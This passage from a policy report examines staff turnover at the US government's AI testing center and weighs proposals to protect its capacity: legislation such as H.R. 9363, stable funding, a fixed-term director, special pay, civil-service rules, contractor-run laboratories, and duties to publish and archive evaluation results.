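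These arguments support replacing leaders and changing priorities far more strongly than they support dismissing large numbers of ordinary staff. The forecasting research supports a balance between temporary and permanent officials, which an agency can lose if too many of either leave. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government notes that efforts to cut the number of appointees often fail, partly because presidents value the flexibility appointees give them. Presidents will therefore probably keep replacing top officials, and agencies will depend on the staff below them for continuity.

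### How far the findings apply to AI staff

The procurement results apply most directly to AI in public services, where much of the work is supervising contractors. Contracts for AI systems also tend to be large and unpredictable, and Spenkuch and colleagues found the biggest effects for contracts of this kind. But contract costs may be the smallest part of the problem, because a system delivered on time and within budget can still wrongly reject disability claims.

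The findings are harder to apply to the testing center, partly because it is so small. If the exit rate rises by 1.6 percentage points, an agency with 10,000 employees will have 160 more departures, and the harm will probably be close to the average for such agencies. A team of 40 will have less than one extra departure on average, and the harm will depend on who leaves. The harm to a small team is therefore harder to predict, and more serious in the worst cases.

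Lewis found that managers kept improving for years. Long service should matter less in AI testing than in, say, running a benefits program, because the field is new and its techniques go out of date quickly. But a new field also has few manuals, so each departure does more harm. This second effect was probably the stronger one in 2024. It should weaken as the center writes down its methods, if it has time to do so before people leave.

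High private-sector pay mostly makes turnover more harmful. Evaluators give up more money by staying, so a small fall in job security or influence can be enough to make one leave, and those who leave are harder to replace. No group of employees in these studies generally had outside offers like those that AI companies make to experienced researchers.

But the skills that attract AI companies also make learning less risky. Gailmard and Patty assume that at least part of an official's expertise is useful only in government. That part is smaller for an AI evaluator than for most officials. Suppose that in the riskier job in the table, an evaluator who has to leave can still get 40 of the 100 units of benefit from another employer. The expected benefit of learning is then 64 (48 from the chance of staying and being heard, plus 40% × 40 from the chance of leaving), again more than the cost of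 50.

An evaluator who may soon need another job would still have reason to practice drawing out a model's hidden abilities, which any AI company values, rather than learn how the center stores its old results. Job insecurity may therefore do little harm to the staff's skills but much more to the center's records, classified work and contacts with other agencies.

Morale could matter more in AI testing than in procurement. The procurement study measured disagreement by party membership, which would be a crude measure for AI evaluators because politicians in both parties have supported the testing center. An order to stop publishing could discourage evaluators regardless of party. Testing also depends heavily on effort that nobody sees. A discouraged evaluator may accept a misleadingly low score and report that a dangerous model is safe, which is more serious than a procurement officer letting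 a contract run slightly over budget.

The Brazilian study is the closest match for what happened across the US government in 2025, because the new mayors replaced ordinary staff as well as managers. But the mayors appointed new people, while Trump froze hiring, which suggests the harm to American agencies could be greater. The testing center is a partial exception, because its evaluators were not dismissed.

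A decline at the center would also be much harder to detect. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco could find a drop of 0.05 standard deviations in Brazilian test scores because pupils in many towns took comparable tests. The center's evaluations cover different models and are mostly private. Even a decline several times as large in the quality of its work would not stand out from the ordinary variation between evaluations.

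## Proposals to protect government AI capacity

Most proposals to protect government AI expertise are bills in Congress, and none had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Nearly all the proposals concern the US testing center, although most of the technologists who left the government in 2025 worked elsewhere. Some would protect the center's existence or funding, and others its leaders, staff or results.

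### Writing the testing center into law

The Commerce Department set up the testing center without a specific law, so a future secretary could close it without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has tried to change this since 2024. He told a hearing in February 2025 that Congress had tried once the year before and would try again (Baksh, 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*). In June 2026 he introduced H.R. 9363 with one Democrat and three other Republicans, and a week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0.

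The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. That would be the testing center's fourth name. Its director would make voluntary agreements with developers, test American and foreign models, and support voluntary standards, but the center would have no regulatory power. The director could also exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the law treats as adversaries. This would give cooperation with UK AISI a legal basis.

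Two less prominent terms would help with turnover. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the center the access that supporters of its informal reporting line want, regardless of who holds which job. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on gaps in the center's staff. No public figure shows how many evaluators leave, so even a rough annual account would help.

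The bill gives the director no fixed term and no protection against removal, and it allows but does not require the director to publish evaluations. It therefore would not have stopped the administration from dropping Collin Burns or halting publication. It also expires five years after becoming law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, it would still be in force for the change of president in January 2029 but not for a change in 2033.

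A secretary could comply with this law by keeping only a director and a handful of staff, even if the center published nothing. Obernolte's supporters can reply that the secretary could no longer close the center openly, and that Congress could demand an explanation if the center stopped working. Those protections are worth having, but they do more to keep the center open than to keep a capable team there.

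The bill's prospects are uncertain. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed it as in committee in late August, and there is no sign of a full House vote since then. Other bills would also put the center into law, including the Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would add a program of shared AI testing facilities, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

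Obernolte's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also covered the center but would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. H.R. 9363 avoids that dispute, which probably helps explain the unanimous vote.

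### The Office of Technology Assessment

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) suggests that a statute by itself is weak protection. Congress created OTA by law in 1972 to give its members expert advice on subjects such as energy, health care and missile defense, and the office published about 750 reports. It had several of the safeguards that reformers now want for the testing center, including a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and a six-year term for its director.

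In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government and began with Congress's own budget. It stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, and the office closed that September. Critics had complained that its studies took too long to help with legislation and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans also thought it was biased, partly because of its skeptical reports on missile defense.

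Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists, though it has no staff or money. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the final budget did not include the funding.

OTA was part of Congress, which wrote its statute and later stopped funding it. The testing center is at risk from the president as well as Congress. Congress had provided for the US Agency for International Development in a 1998 law, yet the agency lost nearly all its staff in 2025. The testing center and UK AISI have no statutes of their own, but both survived changes of government because the new leaders had a use for them.

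These cases suggest that a statute does little against determined opponents who control Congress or the White House. It is more useful against neglect, because a secretary with no strong views on AI testing is less likely to let a center decline if the law requires one and a committee expects a report on it each year.

### Stable money

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would decide separately how much of that to provide. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

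The table compares the center's budget with the proposals and with UK AISI's, at $1.33 to the pound.

| Budget | Amount per year | Compared with the center's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Testing center, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Same |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 2 times |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 10 times |
| UK AISI, as planned in 2025 | £60 million ($80 million) | 8 times |
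| UK AISI, with the October 2026 increase spread over three years | £100 million ($133 million) | 13 times |

These ratios somewhat overstate the difference in testing capacity, because UK AISI also pays for outside research, while the American center gets help from experts whom other agencies pay. But a center with an eighth of its counterpart's budget will still struggle to keep a second specialist in every subject who can take over when the first one leaves.

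Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Members gave the center additional work, such as tracking trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. The Great American AI Act draft would have given the center $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

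Even a larger budget may be unstable, so Congress could let the center spend each year's money over several years. This would make it easier to offer long appointments. Members might reasonably hesitate to give up their yearly leverage over a body whose reports they can't read. Congress could address that concern by requiring the center to brief its committees confidentially.

Independent funding doesn't protect an agency much when its own leaders want it to shrink. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In 2025, however, its acting director, Russell Vought, declined to ask for more money, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

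### A director with a fixed term

Another reform would give the center's director a fixed term of perhaps five or six years and allow removal only for neglect or misconduct. H.R. 9363 doesn't include this idea, though research offers some support for it. Lewis found that federal programs whose chiefs served fixed terms earned higher grades.

A fixed term would have little effect if the president could remove the official early. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but the president can end it early. In August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after her bureau reported weak job growth.

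Whether the Constitution allows such protection depends largely on the director's powers. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because one person with so much executive power has to answer to the president. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) it applied the same rule to a housing finance agency with narrower authority. But the Court has left room for Congress to protect "inferior officers" who have limited duties and do not make policy.

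The director in H.R. 9363 has a fairly good claim to be such an officer because the Commerce Secretary appoints the director and the center can't issue rules or punish companies. The director's role in advising the White House on AI policy weakens the claim. The claim rests on a different exception from the one for members of independent commissions, which was at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

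In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the members of a health panel were inferior officers, partly because a cabinet secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations. If the secretary could neither remove the center's director nor overrule the director's decisions, a court might decide that the post requires nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. To reduce that risk, a law could let the secretary overrule the director's decisions in writing but not alter the test results.

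Fixed terms would have made only a modest difference so far. Elizabeth Kelly and Chris Fall resigned, which a fixed term can't prevent. Of the center's recent directors, only Burns might have kept the job. The White House could also have avoided his departure by objecting to him before his appointment.

### Pay and longer appointments

H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, about $290,000 a year. Filling all 15 posts at that rate would cost about $4.4 million before benefits, nearly half of the center's current budget. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift the limit of 15 but withdrew it, saying the right number was not yet clear. The Senate's Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would let NIST keep using its existing authority to hire such experts until 2035.

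Even $290,000 is far less than a leading AI company can offer an experienced researcher. Supporters of higher pay can point to the technical staff that UK AISI built with its special allowance, and to the high retention in Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Service. Higher pay probably helps a government recruit specialists and keep those who already like the work. But pay does not explain the dismissals of 2025, and raising it does not protect employees whom the government wants to remove.

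Longer appointments would address the loss of staff whose terms run out. A five-year appointment always includes at least one presidential inauguration, whereas a two-year appointment like those in the US Tech Force can begin and end under the same president. Longer terms would therefore keep more staff who remember how the previous administration's tests worked.

AI changes so quickly that some specialists' skills will be out of date within five years. Renewable appointments with time for research would reduce this problem. Brookings argues for a better technical career path inside the civil service, with more chances of promotion. H.R. 9363, by contrast, would require the annual report on staffing gaps to include any recommendations on temporary assignments and fellowships, but it doesn't mention permanent careers.

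The House Science Committee also approved the Workforce for AI Trust Act, 35 to 0. The bill would direct NIST to draw up a national framework of the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI work requires. This could help agencies write better job descriptions than those in the 2024 hiring surge, which Daniel Ho had criticized.

### Civil service protection

The main bill against Schedule Policy/Career is the Saving the Civil Service Act, which Democrats and a Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick, introduced in the House in January 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would stop agencies from moving protected posts into job categories created after September 2020. It would also limit transfers during each presidential term into the older unprotected categories to 1% of an agency's staff or five people, whichever is greater.

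The administration objects to such limits because it wants influential officials to answer to the elected president. Supporters of the limits reply that a president already appoints thousands of people without these protections and can still fire career staff for good cause.

The government had lost very few AI staff to reclassification by mid-2026, so the bill would have limited practical value for them, mainly as a guard against later orders.

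Changing the probation rules would be more relevant to what happened in 2025. Congress could count earlier federal service toward probation, so that an experienced engineer who changed agencies would not lose protection. It could also require a true reason, specific to the person, for each dismissal, which would prevent agencies from sending thousands of people the same letter about poor performance. Managers need probation to correct hiring mistakes quickly, and they could still do that under these rules.

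### Moving the work outside the civil service

Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and nonprofits such as MITRE run other federally funded research centers. Their employees are not civil servants, so Schedule Policy/Career does not apply to them, and OPM could not have ordered these organizations to dismiss new recruits. The laboratories can set their own pay scales, and many of their scientists already have security clearances. South Korea's institute gained similar protection because it is housed in a research organization outside the civil service.

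Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed an AI testing program in the Energy Department. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced system until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and developers who broke the law would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's last recorded step was referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would probably do much of the testing at its laboratories.

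If AI evaluation moved to a laboratory outside the government, some evaluators would not follow it, and companies would have to build new relationships. The laboratory would also depend on federal money, which a hostile administration could withhold without dismissing anyone. Over time, the government might no longer employ anyone able to judge the quality of the laboratory's tests. It could reduce that risk by keeping a small expert team at NIST to choose the questions and check the work, though turnover harms small teams most.

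Others want the government to license private evaluators, often called independent verification organizations. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against paying the testing center to do everything, because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. It says a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the best independent work but rely on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give them a legal role and attract investment in better tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this approach, favors "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases.

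Private evaluators would keep their staff and records when a president leaves. But an evaluator that depends on AI companies for business has an incentive not to upset them. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them. The government could weaken this incentive by assigning evaluators to companies and setting their fees.

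The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry could. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the center has enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release.

Licensing would not remove the need for government experts either, because they would have to decide which evaluators deserve a license and notice when one has run a careless test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so a market for evaluators may develop before the licensing rules are in place.

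### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Three larger proposals would replace voluntary testing with legal duties. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
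| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill, without its original Republican lead sponsor | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Federal safety standards before a company uses or releases a model |

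All three proposals would make the center less dependent on companies' goodwill. A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when its contacts in government change, but it would still have to comply with a law. Legal duties would also give a future administration a reason to retain evaluators, since it would need them or licensed substitutes to carry out the law.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most for expertise inside government but would also need the most staff. If each of five companies needed a resident team of eight evaluators, and each evaluator cost $250,000 a year including benefits and equipment, the 40 evaluators would use up the center's entire $10 million. Without a much larger budget, the law would create jobs the government could not fill. Its sponsors want "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work, as Maloy put it in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,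 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim considers the delay the proposal's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay also creates a political risk, because if the act became law in July 2027, its main duties would begin in January 2029, the month a new president takes office.

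The FRONTIER Act's effect on the testing center is less clear. Obernolte introduced the original version in July 2026, and Trahan cosponsored it. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and placed heavier duties on developers that spend more on AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that this version never mentioned the center. The bill gave the work to a new under secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary could appoint without Senate confirmation. Two offices in the same department could then compete for the same few specialists.

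### A duty to publish and keep results

A duty to publish and archive would reduce what the government loses when staff leave, though it would not stop them from leaving. Existing bills would do only part of this. H.R. 9363 leaves publication up to the center's director and forbids the center to release a company's information without the company's consent. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which the House Science Committee also approved unanimously, would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database of AI flaws. Such a database could preserve findings like the 139 attacks that researchers discovered in NIST's unpublished 2024 exercise.

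A fuller rule could treat publication and archiving separately. The center would store everything needed to repeat each evaluation, in a classified archive if necessary. It would publish a summary within a set time, such as 90 days after a model's release. The director could withhold dangerous details but would have to tell the relevant committees of Congress what was withheld and why.

Companies might share less if they expected bad publicity, and attackers could learn from a careless report. The risk that companies share less is serious under voluntary agreements, because a company can withdraw, but it would matter much less under a mandatory system. Companies can also tolerate some openness. Anthropic, for example, kept cooperating after the joint American and British report of 2024 described weaknesses in Claude's safeguards.

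The Office of Technology Assessment's staff dispersed in 1995, but anyone can still read its reports because it published them and universities kept copies. An archive can't preserve an evaluator's judgment in the same way, but a new evaluator can learn by repeating an old test and seeing where the results differ.

### Insulation and democratic control

Rules that protect experts from politicians also protect them from the voters who elected those politicians. If a president won an election after promising faster AI development, and a director with a six-year term kept issuing alarming reports that slowed it down, neither the president nor the voters could remove the director. This is a realistic worry because AI evaluators often have strong opinions about AI. An insulated center could also grow too close to the companies it tests, and nobody would be able to correct it.

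This objection is strong when it concerns decisions. Deciding whether to block a model requires weighing safety against jobs, military advantage and scientific progress, and elected leaders should answer for it. The SAFE AI draft gives that power to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire.

The objection is much weaker for measurements, such as how many hacking challenges a model can solve, because they don't depend on who won an election. A president can publicly reject the center's advice, but voters can't judge that decision if the president can suppress the results. Publishing them therefore increases democratic control, because it gives Congress and the public evidence they can check.

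The constitutional and democratic case for protecting the center's director weakens as the center gains power to restrict companies. A body that only measures and reports can safely have considerable independence. If Congress adopts a licensing system like MONITOR's, it would do better to separate the evaluators from the officials who grant approval, and to protect only the evaluators.

The center's independence should also have limits. H.R. 9363's five-year expiration would make the center less secure, but it would force Congress to decide whether the center deserved to continue. Regular outside reviews of its tests could expose poor work without letting a president punish an unwelcome result.

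### Which departures each proposal would prevent

This table rates each proposal against the ways AI staff have left or could leave. "Partly" means the proposal would make the loss less likely or less harmful but could easily fail.

| Proposal | Closure or layoff | Dismissal on probation | Dismissal after reclassification | End of a fixed term | Better-paid job | Removal of the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
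| H.R. 9363's legal status for the center | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Multi-year money | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Director removable only for cause | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if courts allow it |
| Special pay | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Longer or permanent appointments | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Saving the Civil Service Act | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
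| Stricter rules for probationary dismissals | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Work at a contractor-run laboratory | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Duty to publish and archive | No, but saves records | No, but saves records | No, but saves records | No, but saves records | No, but saves records | No, but saves records |
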